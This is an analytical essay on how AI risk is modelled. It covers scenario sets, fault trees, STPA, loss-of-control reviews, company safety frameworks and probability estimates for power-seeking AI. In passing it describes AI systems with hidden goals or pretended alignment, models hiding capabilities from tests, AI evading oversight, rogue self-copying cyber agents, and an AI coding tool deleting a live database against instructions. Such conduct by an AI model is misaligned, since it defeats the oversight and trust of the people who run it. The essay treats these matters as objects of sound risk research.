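Some organisations write several very different scenarios rather than rely on one. A common way to choose them is *morphological analysis*. Analysts list the main uncertainties and the forms each could take, combine them in every possible way, and remove the combinations that don't make sense. The 30 combinations behind the Ottawa workshop's five futures are a small example.

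The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published five scenarios in July 2025. Its *Advanced AI Possible Futures* describes how CFG started with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI. To keep the factors as independent of one another as possible, CFG removed some, such as job losses, which depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. This left nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster and whether the United States, China and the European Union have joined a binding safety agreement.

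Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The team checked the answers in pairs and triplets for combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It then grouped the remaining sets into about ten typical futures and kept those that seemed most useful to policymakers.

The elimination depends heavily on judgement. CFG ruled out an all-out race between the American and Chinese governments unless AI could already speed up AI research, because it thought governments wouldn't otherwise see AI as a high enough priority. But governments have started expensive technological races for weaker reasons. CFG also left out futures in which powerful models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It thought misuse was more relevant to policy, though it didn't consider these futures unlikely. The published scenarios therefore overrepresent misuse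 compared with the full set of possibilities, and readers can't estimate how likely it is by counting the scenarios that include it.

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) used a similar process in 2023. It gave each of five uncertainties two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It then tested every outcome against the others, which reduced the combinations to 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. More than 70 experts took part in the project.

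GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates that work. It has six "critical uncertainties": AI's capability, who has access to it, security, adoption, the loss of jobs, and cooperation between countries. Each scenario gets a score from 1 to 5 on each of them. A score of 1 for capability still means AI much more capable than today's. The five scenarios are:

- *Slow Burn*: progress slows and AI causes less disruption than expected.
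- *Open Frontier*: progress slows, but freely available models catch up with the best private ones and criminals make wide use of them.
- *Augmented Growth*: progress continues, people stay involved in most work, and the economy booms.
- *Transformation Economy*: progress continues and AI replaces many office workers, with most of the profits going abroad.
- *Take-Off*: AI outperforms experts at nearly everything from 2029, and systems with hidden goals gain significant control over critical systems.

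GO-Science gives no probabilities for its scenarios, and it leaves out any action by the British government so that officials can test their own policies in each one. A department might find that a retraining scheme works in *Augmented Growth* but fails in *Transformation Economy*, where there are far fewer jobs to retrain for.

Nobody can grade these scenarios the way *AI 2027* was graded by its own writers, because GO-Science expects the real future to include elements of each, so almost any outcome would be compatible with the set. Readers can still check whether the parts of a scenario fit together and whether the set leaves out something important. GO-Science points out that its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI will be more widely used. None of the five describes a possible future in which AI is very capable but companies and the public mostly refuse to use it.

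The scores also don't show how the world gets from one state to another. In *Take-Off*, AI systems pick up hidden goals during training, and competition with China leads developers to neglect safety. Both causes come from the narrative that GO-Science wrote around the scores. A scenario built from a combination of outcomes starts from its end state, whereas *AI 2027* was written forward, one step at a time. *AI 2027* is therefore more useful for finding a weak link in a chain of events, while the sets of scenarios have the advantage of not depending on one chain.

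Several sets of scenarios can contain similar futures because the sets influenced one another, so the similarity doesn't show that those futures are likely. CFG modeled its scenarios partly on Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, exchanged informal feedback with the AI Futures Project, and found support for its choice of method in the earlier British scenarios.

### Scenario scrutiny

A written scenario can also test a policy. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes writing a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. If the policy's supporters can't write one, there is probably something wrong with the policy. Ordinary scenario planning explores different futures and prepares for them, while scenario scrutiny looks for the point at which a particular plan fails.

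Many American proposals, for example, aim to beat China to AGI. The writer of a scenario also has to say what happens afterwards. China might start a crash programme and catch up within a year. The United States would then have to decide what to do with that year. Its options might include sabotage, a deal, or enjoying the economic growth, and a policymaker who can't choose between them doesn't yet have a plan.

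The AI Futures Project suggests asking at each step whether every actor is already doing what best serves its interests. This tends to expose treaties that countries would have good reasons to break. The project's writers found a similar problem in one of their own stories, in which they wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause. They realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. Earlier in the story, they added a crash programme to develop it, and this work became one of their policy priorities.

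The project acknowledges the method's drawbacks. Stories take longer to read than a list of principles, and they don't show which details matter or how confident the writer is. Writers can also become too attached to the future they have described. Passing the test doesn't prove that a policy is good.

The result also depends on which story the writer tests the policy in. The project's example is a law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In the project's own scenario for 2027, such a law achieves little, because OpenBrain has to choose between losing control of its AI and losing the race to China, and the threat of a lawsuit hardly affects either risk. In a story about criminals misusing a company's products, the same law might prevent a disaster. The project accepts that the result depends on the story, and replies that people can then argue openly about which story is more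 plausible.

Failing the test is harder to interpret than the project suggests. While writing *AI 2027*, the team tried for some time to write a hopeful ending in which the world slows down for longer than a few months, but Lifland says they couldn't make the international politics seem realistic. A long slowdown may be very hard to achieve, or a few people, most of them researchers and forecasters, may have been unable to think of the diplomacy that would make it work. The team has since returned to the problem of what governments should do, and the AI Futures Project released its next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026.

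One reader objected to the idea that actors follow their interests, because leaders sometimes act out of ego or on a whim. A policy that works in a scenario where governments act sensibly could therefore fail with real governments. The writer also usually wants the policy to succeed, and can make its opponents a little slow or cooperative without noticing. The test would be harder to pass if someone who disliked the policy wrote the opponents' moves.

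## How is a harm broken into causal steps?

A written scenario contains many details that don't affect its outcome. In *AI 2027*, the catastrophe would be the same if OpenBrain earned a few billion dollars less. Analysts who use causal-chain methods keep only the links that the harm depends on, then look for what could break each one.

According to Touzet and colleagues, a well-formed pathway names five things:

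- *The hazard* or threat that sets events in motion.
- *The preconditions*, circumstances that have to hold for the hazard to matter.
- *The intermediate events*, in causal order, including what people do and what state the technology is in.
- *The barriers*, safeguards that may hold or fail along the way.
- *The final harm*.

Their phishing example, which ends in a power cut, has all five. The precondition is that a company releases the model without sufficient safeguards, and the barriers are the defences that fail to detect the attack. But a stolen password doesn't cause a power cut by itself, so several more events must come between the undetected attack and the power cut. Touzet and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration and don't describe these events. Omitting them would be a serious flaw in a pathway meant to guide action, because they may be the hardest part of the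 attack.

A pathway that leaves out barriers makes the harm look easier to cause than it is, because it omits everyone trying to prevent it.

### Four ways to draw the steps

To build a fault tree, analysts write the harm at the top and the events that could cause it underneath. They join these events with AND if all are necessary and with OR if any one is enough. They then break down each event in the same way until they reach causes that need no further explanation.

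Touzet and colleagues sketch a tree for a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. It has four causes: AI produces convincing fakes, human overseers fail to detect them, AI delivers the disinformation to persuadable voters, and a platform's recommendation algorithm amplifies it. The sketch has ANDs and ORs but no brackets, so a reader could take it to mean that amplification alone would be enough. A more sensible reading is:

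fakes AND missed detection AND (targeting OR amplification)

On this reading, the tree has two *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the harm. One combines fakes, missed detection and targeting, and the other replaces targeting with amplification. A ban on targeted political messages would therefore block only one route to the harm, while reliable detection of fakes would block both. These results depend on how analysts use brackets to group the failures.

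An event tree starts with an event and traces what could happen next. In the phishing example, the initiating event is the model's release, and three yes-or-no questions follow. Does anyone adapt the model for attacks? Do existing defences detect the attack? If not, does the attack compromise critical infrastructure? A branch ends at the first reassuring answer, so there are four possible outcomes, not eight. Engineers often combine event trees with fault trees, using the event tree to put the safeguards in order and a fault tree to work out why each one might fail.

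A *bow-tie diagram* puts a critical event in the middle. Analysts work backward to its causes in a fault tree on the left and forward to its consequences in an event tree on the right, and mark the barriers on both sides. In Touzet and colleagues' example, the critical event is people losing effective control of a powerful AI agent. The causes on the left include unexpected new capabilities and an AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals, and the barriers include adversarial testing and limits on computing power. On the right, the AI gains resources and causes harm worldwide unless barriers such as an internationally coordinated shutdown stop it.

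One of the barriers on the right is human oversight, even though the event in the middle is the loss of human control. Some oversight might survive, but the diagram doesn't show how. A bow-tie also shows working and proposed safeguards in the same way, so it can make a system look better protected than it is.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines how a system is controlled, rather than relying on a chain of failures. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent. They then draw the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller gives instructions and receives information about the results. The controller can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. Analysts look for *unsafe control actions*, such as an instruction that comes too late or should never have been given, and then for the reasons a controller might take them.

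For example, a company might have an automated checker that approves or blocks a model's answers, and a team that monitors the model after release. The checker could approve a dangerous answer because the user disguised the request, and the team could override it too late. Together they can fail to control the model even when the checker follows its rules and the team works at its usual speed.

| Method | Starting point | Direction of reasoning | What analysts get |
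|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | The harm | Backward to its causes | The smallest combinations of failures that cause it |
| Event tree | An initiating event | Forward through each safeguard | The range of possible outcomes |
| Bow-tie | A critical event in the middle | Backward to causes and forward to consequences | The barriers before and after the event |
| STPA | The losses to prevent | From the losses to the control loops, then around each loop | Unsafe instructions and missing feedback |

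These diagrams show which claims need evidence, but they contain no evidence that any step could really happen, so an analyst can draw a neat tree from false claims.

### Chin's method

Chin applies the same steps to six risks, including cyberattacks, environmental damage, conflict between states and gradual loss of control. For each risk, Chin describes it along seven dimensions, identifies a hazard, an event and a consequence, and then adds a flowchart of one example and a historical precedent. Gradual loss of control is the hardest test of the method because it happens over many years and no single AI system causes it.

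| Dimension | What it distinguishes | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Deliberate or accidental harm | Unintentional |
| Competency | AI that succeeds at something unwanted, or fails at something wanted | Variable |
| Entity | Harm from humans, AI or both | Variable |
| Polarity | One agent, or several interacting | Multi-agent |
| Linearity | A direct chain, or feedback and unforeseen interactions | Non-linear |
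| Reach | Harm to those involved, or to outsiders | Internalised (those involved) |
| Order | A direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect | Variable |

The dimensions help analysts find precautions that apply to many risks. For accidental harms, Chin suggests clearer accountability and studying the causes of past incidents. For harms that involve several agents, analysts can map how the agents interact. Chin recommends STPA for non-linear risks.

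Some of the labels are doubtful. Chin's discussion of gradual loss of control lists competency and order as variable, but the paper's closing summary labels them "competent" and "first-order". The label for reach is also odd. Chin reserves "internalised" for harm that mostly stays with the people directly involved, but a worker can lose a job to an AI system that other people built and bought. Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective, but if one author can label the same risk in two ways, two analysts could easily disagree and choose different precautions.

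The hazard in this case is AI with general capabilities, the event is that AI displaces human labour, and the consequence is that humans lose autonomy. In the flowchart, capable AI comes into wide use and pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford what they need to survive, which is a different harm from losing autonomy. Either harm can occur without the other. People in a poor democracy might go hungry even though they have a say over their society, and an income guarantee could prevent destitution without giving anyone back their influence. An analyst would therefore need a separate pathway for each harm.

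The flowchart is more useful for finding where to act. In most of Chin's cases, a developer could reduce the danger at the start of the chain, for example by making a model less capable of cyberattacks. Here the hazard comes from the same general abilities that make AI useful, so people want them. Chin therefore places most of the precautions later in the chain, in how society adopts AI and whether people's basic needs are met when their wages disappear. Governments and employers make those decisions, so a safety policy that applies only to AI developers would not cover most of this pathway.

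Chin's precedent is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. A single large sell order, followed by selling from high-speed trading algorithms, wiped almost $1 trillion off American share prices, which recovered in less than half an hour. Chin points out that the crash took minutes but the shift to automated trading had taken years. The comparison shows that algorithms can interact in ways nobody planned after people have slowly come to depend on them. It doesn't support the other steps in the flowchart, because nobody lost their autonomy in the crash and the market recovered almost at once, which people could not do after a real loss of control.

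The method also allows pathways with very little detail. For conflict between states, Chin's hazard is an unstable geopolitical environment, and the event "could be triggered by any event". Wars can start this way, but the description gives a planner nothing to watch for. Chin states that each flowchart covers only one way a risk could unfold and that the paper assigns no probabilities.

### From a vague threat to a specified one

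Dubber and Lazar tried to describe one threat in the detail they found missing from other accounts. They trace this lack of detail to arguments like those of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, early writers on AI risk who held that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be impossible to contain. Such arguments describe what the AI would be like but not how it would do damage. Dubber and Lazar find the same gap in more recent surveys of AI risk.

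Their own example of a threat is a military AI agent that plans and carries out cyber operations without human direction. States would build it because being able to damage another country's infrastructure is a powerful means of coercion. The danger is that its makers then lose control of it. They liken a rogue physical weapon to an industrial accident, because it would soon run out of fuel and ammunition. A rogue software agent needs neither and can copy itself.

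This account includes an actor, a motive, a target and a reason why the usual limits on damage might not apply. Dubber and Lazar want states to keep such agents out of the hands of rogue actors, to research ways of disabling one that has escaped control, and to give essential services backups that don't depend on computers. Each precaution interrupts the pathway at a different point, so the backups would still help if the other two failed.

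Another strength is that the threat doesn't require superintelligence, so readers who think superintelligence is far away can still assess it. But Dubber and Lazar call the development of these agents inevitable, and that forecast about governments needs its own evidence. When they wrote, in mid-2025, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous one.

The final harm in Dubber and Lazar's account may also be smaller than the word "catastrophic" suggests. They take their definition from the legal scholar Richard Posner, who puts the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed roughly 230,000 people, at the lower end of the scale. Chin's threshold is several million deaths. A pathway could therefore count as catastrophic for Dubber and Lazar but fall short of Chin's threshold by a factor of more than ten, even if they agreed about every step.

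### How concrete are the published scenarios?

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and related dangers, examined how detailed the literature on loss of control is. Its paper *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for passages with either a detailed story of the events leading to an outcome or a detailed argument for how an AI could cause it. Of these, 40 scenarios fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions of loss of control.

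Their last test was whether they could estimate the cost of the outcome, either from an existing figure for a similar disaster or from their own rough calculation. Only 12 scenarios passed. Four ended in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four involved war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and manipulation of people.

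Stix and colleagues wanted to sort these by severity and persistence. Severity means how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence means how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing, which they compare to interrupting a row of falling dominoes without having to stand the fallen ones up again. They used economic loss as a stand-in for both, and converted it to a score with this formula:

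score = 100 × log₁₀(loss in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

On this scale, human extinction scores 100, and each tenfold increase in the loss adds about 7 points. Stix and colleagues set the lower boundary of loss of control at $1.4 billion, which scores 62. They took this figure from a 2011 American government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. Events below the boundary are called "deviation". Above it, eight of the 12 scenarios counted as "bounded" loss of control, which people can eventually contain, and the four that ended in human extinction counted as "strict".

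The sorting is less informative than it looks, because Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for both axes, so a scenario's persistence and severity scores are always equal. They say the two are roughly equivalent for these scenarios, but persistence matters most when it differs from severity. A short, devastating blackout and a computer worm that does little financial damage but can't be removed would call for very different preparations, and this scale separates them only by cost.

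None of the scenarios fell into the deviation category, and the least costly came to about $30 billion. Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" shouldn't cover minor incidents, even though the definition in the EU's code of practice could include them. The scenarios are evidence of how writers use the term, but they are little help in deciding which events deserve attention, because people who write about loss of control tend to choose dramatic outcomes. Incidents that Stix and colleagues would exclude already happen. In one they describe, an AI coding system deleted a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing. They accept that some such incidents may be early warnings.

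The test for concreteness also depended more on each scenario's outcome than on the steps leading to it. Extinction passes easily because its cost is simple to calculate, as Stix and colleagues point out, even if the steps leading to it are vague. So fewer than 12 scenarios may well have a convincing chain of steps. A carefully argued scenario would have failed if nobody could calculate the cost of its outcome.

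### Pathways in rules and company policies

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), as Chin quotes it, defines risk modelling as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" by which a systemic risk from a model might become real. A company that signs the code first identifies its model's systemic risks and writes scenarios for each one. It bases its risk modelling on those scenarios, then estimates how probable and severe the harm is. A label such as "moderate" is enough for these estimates. The company must describe the results to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market.

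The code makes pathways part of the reasoning behind a release, but lets companies decide how many scenarios are "appropriate" and how detailed they should be. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code is voluntary. A company could comply with the code's wording in a few short paragraphs, unless the AI Office objected.

Companies had begun mapping pathways before the code. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes this as the central part of threat modelling in its *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). For cyber risks, its members usually start from the worst outcome, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). They can find candidates in past attacks such as NotPetya, destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017. They also have to decide which attackers to consider, because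 a novice and a state agency need very different amounts of help from a model. They reason backward from the harm, as the builders of a fault tree do, but usually don't draw the tree.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is one of the more explicit versions of this approach. Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes and looks for causal pathways to them, which it calls threat scenarios. It then tests whether a model could "substantially contribute" to any of them. If so, Meta commits to releasing the model only with safeguards that bring the risk back down. Because the pathways determine what Meta tests for and can delay a release, the company has reason to describe them accurately but also to define them narrowly.

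For loss of control, Meta instead looks for control mechanisms that many pathways would have to get past. It identifies two: the ability to evaluate a model before release and the ability to monitor it in use. In one of its scenarios, new AI capabilities appear faster than the company can test for them. Meta doesn't try to list the harms that could follow a loss of control, because it thinks nobody can foresee many of them. This approach resembles the left side of a bow-tie without the right side, because Meta simply assumes that once control has gone, "catastrophic harm would eventually materialize".

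This is a reasonable approach for a company deciding what to protect. If most routes to disaster include a failure of monitoring, Meta can protect its monitoring without knowing which disaster would follow. But the approach doesn't describe a full pathway, because it leaves out the final harm and gives no argument that failed monitoring would lead to catastrophe. Meta also withholds the detailed steps of its scenarios while it considers how to balance openness with security, so outsiders can't tell whether it has worked them out.

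In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. Only Meta and xAI had published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways, and they scored highest on risk modelling, at 41 and 31 per cent. The other ten scored between 4 and 29 per cent. Stelling and colleagues rated xAI's five-step description of one kind of misuse as the best practice in the industry.

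Stelling and colleagues assessed an earlier Meta policy, the *Frontier AI Framework*, which had a threat scenario for each catastrophic outcome. They found even these scenarios too coarse. One described an entire automated attack on a well-defended company network in a short paragraph, without separating out steps that a defender could interrupt. They recommended that Meta identify the individual steps, for example with event trees or fault trees. Meta's newer framework still describes most of its scenarios in a sentence or a paragraph.

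The scores measure what companies have committed to in writing, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The assessment comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit whose researchers wrote *The Role of Risk Modeling* with Touzet and helped develop the standard behind the criteria. A different group might have given risk modelling less weight. But most of the policies contain no pathway, which anyone can check.

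Outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Their paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), recommends that reviewers draw up their own pathways to harm and compare them with the developer's.

### Harm without a single culprit

Meta includes a risk in its framework only if it meets four conditions. Meta must be able to simulate a causal pathway to the harm, and the harm must be catastrophic, impossible to cause with existing tools other than general-purpose AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta says that gradual harms can still be serious, and leaves them to its other safety processes. Stix and colleagues also left out human disempowerment, because they considered it too uncertain for their method.

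These exclusions support the main objection to causal chains, that they suit a single actor and a single event. A criminal who misuses a model takes a series of steps, and an analyst can look for a way to stop each one. But a harm that grows out of millions of ordinary decisions may have no initiating event, no culprit and no moment at which a safeguard fails. Analysts who study only the harms they can draw as a chain may conclude that the most serious risks come from attackers and rogue machines, simply because those risks are easier to draw.

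The sociologist Charles Perrow described a version of this problem long before modern AI. His theory of *normal accidents* concerns systems with many interacting parts, where trouble spreads quickly from one part to another. Small failures can combine in unforeseen ways and cause a disaster, even though each part seems to work as intended. Chin gives the example of a highly optimised global supply chain, where a minor disruption sets off feedback that brings down the whole system.

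Fault trees have trouble with the kind of accident Perrow's theory describes, because analysts have to think of a combination of failures before they can draw it. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 161,700 possible groups of three. Nobody would examine them all, and the dangerous one may look harmless. The Flash Crash illustrates this problem better than it illustrates gradual loss of control, because the trading algorithms could each follow their own rules and still drive prices down together.

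The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes *decisive* AI risks, in which one overwhelming event causes the catastrophe, from *accumulative* ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society until it collapses from an event it could once have survived. An analyst working backward from an accumulative collapse might mistake that last event for the cause. If it was a cyberattack, the analyst might recommend better defences against cyberattacks, which would leave the society just as vulnerable to a bank failure.

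Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could cause *gradual disempowerment*. As Dubber and Lazar summarise the argument, small advances in AI could steadily erode human influence over the economy, culture and government, even without a sudden leap in ability or a hostile AI. The economy, culture and government serve people partly because they depend on them. For example, a government that needs its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI did most of the work, that reason would weaken, and voters might find it harder to get their way.

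Gradual loss of control is the hardest case for a causal chain, because people could choose and benefit from every step. A company that replaces its accountants with AI, for example, hasn't breached any safeguard. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a possible "creeping problem", in which nobody can say when control was lost. An event tree requires an identifiable moment of loss, because each branch depends on whether something has happened yet.

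Analysts can deal with some slow harms by treating the slow change as a precondition. Stix and colleagues call this precondition a "state of vulnerability". Companies and governments gradually give AI systems more access and authority, until a malfunction or an AI with the wrong goals could cause a loss of control. Analysts don't have to predict the trigger, because limiting where AI systems operate and what they can do there reduces the harm a trigger could cause. This approach answers Kasirzadeh's point well because it considers the weakened society as well as the last event. It doesn't help much with gradual disempowerment, which may never need a trigger.

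STPA addresses Perrow's concern more directly. Its users look for places where control is inadequate even if every part works, so they don't have to list every combination of broken parts. Touzet and colleagues consider it well suited to complex systems that mix people and technology. Analysts can still leave an important control loop out of their diagram, just as they can leave a branch off a fault tree. But a missing loop may be easier to notice, because a reviewer can go through the controllers one by one and check how each would detect a problem.

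In principle, STPA also suits the argument about disempowerment, which is largely about people losing control over institutions that used to respond to them. The examples so far have been much narrower. *The Role of Risk Modeling* applies STPA to how a single company releases a model. Chin recommends STPA for non-linear risks and classes gradual loss of control as one, but then describes that risk with a one-way flowchart from capable AI to people who can't afford to live.

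Extending STPA from a company to a whole society would be difficult because an STPA study begins by identifying the losses to prevent. The operators of a nuclear plant all agree that a meltdown is a loss, but governments, employers and workers may not agree on whether handing a particular job to AI is a loss.

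## Can a probability be put on a pathway?

Once analysts have chosen a harm and the steps that lead to it, they can try to estimate how likely it is. The arithmetic is easy, but finding good numbers for the steps is much harder, as is knowing whether the answer reflects the world or only how the analyst divided up the problem.

### Multiplying and adding

If every step in a chain has to happen, the probability of the whole chain is the product of the steps' probabilities. The analyst has to estimate each one on the assumption that all the earlier steps have already happened. With three steps:

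P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Made-up figures can show the calculation for the phishing pathway that ends in a power cut. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that someone adapts the model for attacks after a company releases it. If someone does, there is a 20 per cent chance that defences miss the attack, and a missed attack has a 10 per cent chance of cutting off the power. The chance of a power cut by this route is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1 per cent.

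Separate routes to the same harm add up, less their overlap, because a case in which both routes succeed would otherwise count twice:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Two independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each give a total of 19 per cent, not 20.

It is easy to ignore the word "given", and doing so can produce a very wrong answer. Suppose a developer has three safeguards against a dangerous model, and each fails 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But if all three rely on the same tests, and the model hides its abilities from those tests 5 per cent of the time, all three fail together at least 5 per cent of the time. That is at least 50 times as often, even though each safeguard still fails only 10 per cent of the time.

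Links between routes can lower the total probability. If two routes each have a 10 per cent chance of causing mass harm, the chance that at least one does so is 19 per cent if they are independent, but 10 per cent if they always succeed or fail together. An analyst who has ignored such links therefore can't correct the estimate just by rounding it up. Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook these dependencies.

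### Six premises about power-seeking AI

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, put probabilities on an argument that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The argument concerns systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy.

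Two reviewers gave their own probabilities for the same six premises. Eli Lifland, who later helped write *AI 2027*, gave his in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gave his in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Each percentage assumes that the earlier premises are true.

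| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| 4. Some of those in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 95% |
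| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| All six | about 5% | 30% | 69% |

Carlsmith gave his lowest probabilities to the third and fifth premises. On the third, he expected ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before anyone used them. On the fifth, he pointed out that $1 trillion of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, falls far short of the defeat of humanity.

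He didn't put much trust in the total. It ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent when he tried low and high figures for the premises. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent, in a note that gives only the new total.

Lifland agreed with him exactly on the first and last premises. Lifland's probabilities for the other four were at most twice as high, but his overall probability was about six times as high. Because the probabilities are multiplied, several modest disagreements can produce a very large one. Two people may therefore differ widely on the chance of catastrophe without disagreeing much on any claim they could investigate together.

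### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite end and ask how humanity might come through. They describe four "survival stories":

- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
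- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that does have the goal of destroying humanity.

AI destroys humanity only if all four stories fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four weighted coins, with humanity surviving at the first head. They calculate the result for several imaginary people with different opinions. Each figure below is the chance that a story comes true if the ones to its left have failed.

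| Imaginary person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

The strong optimist is nine times as hopeful as the pessimist about each story, and as a result the pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times as high. (The paper applies this figure to the chance of survival, which is a slip. Those chances are 99.99 per cent and about 34 per cent.)

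Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the danger is significant, "say at least 5%". Suppose you are 80 per cent confident that one of the two plateaus will save humanity. To keep the chance of destruction at or below 5 per cent, you would still need to be at least 75 per cent confident that alignment or oversight will work if neither plateau does. They consider this a lot of confidence to need, given the problems they find with each story.

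The argument is useful because it makes optimists explain what they are relying on. But 75 per cent confidence doesn't seem excessive to someone who thinks the technical problems are fairly tractable. The 5 per cent figure also depends on the number of stories. Cappelen and colleagues accept that a reader could add a fifth, to cover ways of surviving that they haven't thought of. If the moderate optimist gave it a 50 per cent chance, like the others, the risk would fall from 6.25 to about 3 per cent.

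The later figures in each row are also hard to estimate. To judge how likely oversight is to work, a reader has to imagine a world where science hit no barrier, nobody managed a ban, and powerful AI systems have goals that threaten humanity. These systems would presumably try to evade oversight. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that the conflicts that make alignment difficult would also make AI harder to control. Oversight is therefore probably less likely to work in that world than a reader would guess when thinking about oversight by itself.

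The moderate optimist's 6.25 per cent is close to Carlsmith's original 5 per cent, but neither is evidence for the other. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years and include destruction by terrorists who misuse AI. Carlsmith's estimate runs only to 2070 and counts only AI systems that seek power for themselves.

### Do long chains give low answers?

Soares thinks Carlsmith's way of arguing tends to give answers that are much too low. He says people who want to seem reasonable avoid extreme probabilities, and so put each step near a half. With n steps, the combined probability then tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.6 per cent for six steps and 12.5 per cent for three, and Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between them. This error is called the *multiple-stage fallacy*.

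The multiplication is valid for any events, but people fail to raise the later probabilities after imagining that the earlier steps have come true. Soares gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who had divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into stages. If Trump got through the first few, whatever had carried him that far would probably help him with the rest. Similarly, if AI systems have already sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage, they are probably hard to control.

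Soares may have made the same mistake. The appendix to Carlsmith's report compresses its argument into three premises, and Soares's figures for those gave a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe. When he quickly put numbers on the original six premises, he got 69 per cent, and he took the difference as a sign that these later figures were too low. Carlsmith's short version gives about 5 per cent (65% × 35% × 20%), the same as his long one, but he had tried to keep his numbers consistent across versions, so the match isn't an independent check.

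Carlsmith replies to Soares that some arguments really do have many parts. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards get struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, merging all this into one premise would only hide how much has to happen. Carlsmith thinks it takes judgement to decide how many steps an argument really has. If something makes several steps likely at once, it should become a premise itself. In Trump's case, that premise could have been that he was a very effective campaigner.

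That is good advice, though the analyst still has to find the common cause. Carlsmith had some sympathy for one of the criticisms and had been considering revising his fifth premise, because most scenarios where AI does a trillion dollars of damage may be ones where it goes on to take over.

Soares also applies the method to survival, breaking it into a chain of conditions. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and handle it competently. Cautious-looking probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent give a 22.5 per cent chance of survival, and so a 77.5 per cent chance of catastrophe. These aren't his own estimates; he uses them to show that someone who avoids extreme numbers will get a low risk by breaking down catastrophe and a high one by breaking down survival.

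The survival stories have this problem too, because catastrophe happens only if every one of them fails. The moderate optimist's 6.25 per cent is four 50 per cent chances multiplied together.

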